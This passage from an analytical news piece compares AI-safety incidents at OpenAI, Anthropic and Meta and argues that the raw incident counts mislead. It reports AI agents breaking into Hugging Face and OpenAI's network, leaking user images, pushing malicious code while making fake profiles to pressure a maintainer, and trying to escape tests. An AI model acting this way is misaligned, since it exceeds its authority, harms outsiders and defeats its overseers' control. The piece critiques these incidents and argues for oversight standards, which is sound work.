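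The contractor's mistake does not excuse the developers. Meta and Anthropic chose Irregular and supplied powerful models for dangerous tests, so they could have checked the internet connection themselves or watched what the models did. In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security firm Embroidery, said the incidents showed how little care companies had put into such tests, adding, "They don't monitor what's happening." His criticism, made in August, weeks before the public heard of the two employees' emails, is close to what the employees had complained about.

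Anthropic's other case came from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. An Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Whether this belongs in Anthropic's total is unclear, since the company had trained the model but the institute was running the test.

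As far as the public knows, OpenAI's record is clearly the most serious of the four. Its agents cooperated for days, took control of part of another company's systems and then attacked OpenAI's own network. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Its agents also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to Mills. Nothing in the published accounts of the Anthropic and Meta cases is on that scale.

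OpenAI's training may explain part of the difference. The company had trained IM1 to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both qualities helped it keep attacking Hugging Face. But rivals also want persistent agents that can work in teams, because customers will pay for them. The combination may have caused trouble at OpenAI first without being unique to the company.

### Why the counts mislead

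Published totals range from six incidents at OpenAI to tens of thousands at OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, came with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The Times counted about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's models broke into organisations or tried to. Kahn wrote in late September that, since admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. According to Mills's sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them.

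These numbers differ because they count different things. The six were examples OpenAI selected. The Times counted intrusions and attempts. The tens of thousands include any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, whether or not it succeeded, and some come from tests in which the company deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have harmed anyone.

Comparing companies is even harder, because the number of incidents a company discloses depends mostly on how many tests it runs, how often its models misbehave in them, how many of those cases it finds, and how many of those it makes public. A company may disclose many incidents because it trains its models carelessly, but also because it tests a lot, searches its logs thoroughly or is open about what it finds.

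Suppose one company runs a million tests and its models misbehave in 1% of them, while another runs 10,000 tests and its models misbehave in 5%. The first has 10,000 incidents and the second has 500, although the first company's models misbehave one-fifth as often. If the first finds and publishes 90% of its incidents and the second only 10%, the public will hear of 9,000 incidents at the safer company and 50 at the other. Real companies run enough tests for this to matter, with Mills's sources putting the number at hundreds of thousands or more.

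Rates can also mislead. Anthropic reported in September that its Opus 5.5 model had tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs, but in these experiments the model could not complete its task without escaping. The figure shows how often the model tries to escape when it has a strong incentive to. It can't be used to estimate the number of escape attempts in ordinary tests, or be compared with another company's figure from an experiment that gave the model less reason to escape.

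OpenAI's total is probably high partly because it has received so much attention. Since July, members of Congress, state attorneys general, Transluce and several newspapers have been looking for further incidents, and OpenAI has been reviewing its own logs. An expert told Scientific American after the July disclosure that some companies may not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI. If so, ranking companies by known cases makes those that disclose less look better.

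But OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki while it dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach, as TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes. Outsiders exposed several of the other incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own, but only after OpenAI's admission had given every developer a reason to check its records. The known count of OpenAI's incidents is therefore probably too low, and its rivals' counts may be even further below the true figures.

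The Times is correct that OpenAI has the most known cases, but that does not establish that OpenAI's models misbehave most often. The severity of the Hugging Face breach is better evidence against the company, since any firm would find it hard to hide an attack of that size from its victim for long. To compare rates fairly, an outside body would have to run the same tests on every company's models under the same conditions and publish all the results.

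### Whether other companies ignored warnings too

No comparable emails from Google, Meta or Anthropic are publicly known. The nearest parallel is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ABC News, Coxon said on September 8 that the two companies focused more on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

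Coxon had seen both companies from the inside, and his criticism supports the idea that the same pressure exists at each. It does not show that anyone warned Anthropic's executives about a particular weakness in its tests, or that the executives cited a release date in reply. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to find a way to slow development if it became too rapid. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so it is poor evidence that managers were ignoring their staff.

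The absence of known emails at Anthropic or Meta is weak evidence too. The public learned of the ones at OpenAI only because somebody let reporters see them, and OpenAI has attracted more reporters than its rivals this year. Staff at the other two companies might never have questioned the use of an outside contractor for tests of this kind, or might have questioned it and got a good answer, or questioned it and kept quiet afterwards, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

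### New managers or rules for everyone

If OpenAI's executives were unusually careless, replacing them, as Gary Marcus wants, would address the cause. The main evidence that they were is the emails and the months in which staff saw signs of trouble and did not stop the tests. But new managers at OpenAI would not have prevented the four intrusions that resulted from Irregular's mistake. They would also face the same competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo blames OpenAI's security and training for much of its trouble, but he thinks those competitors are not much better.

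Helen Toner had said in August, in the same article as Korman, that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving so fast that they did not take the time to do things well. If she is right, a company that slows down to monitor its tests loses ground to one that does not, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for "stronger, shared standards for how evaluation environments are built and secured". Anthropic had just blamed a contractor, so it had an interest in presenting the problem as the whole field's, but the contractor did work for at least two rival companies, and the same mistake affected both.

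Such standards would need to cover tests of unreleased models, including those run by contractors, because the intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta happened in such tests. They could also require each company to report incidents by the same definition and to state how many tests it had run, which OpenAI's voluntary framework cannot make its rivals do. Lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI's experience in September suggests that any such law should require companies to show regularly that the switch works.

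Common rules and new management at OpenAI are compatible remedies. The public evidence about the incidents supports common rules more strongly, because models from several companies attacked outsiders, and staff at two of those companies did not notice at first. The case for new management depends much more on what OpenAI's executives knew and how they responded, which the public knows only from a paraphrase.
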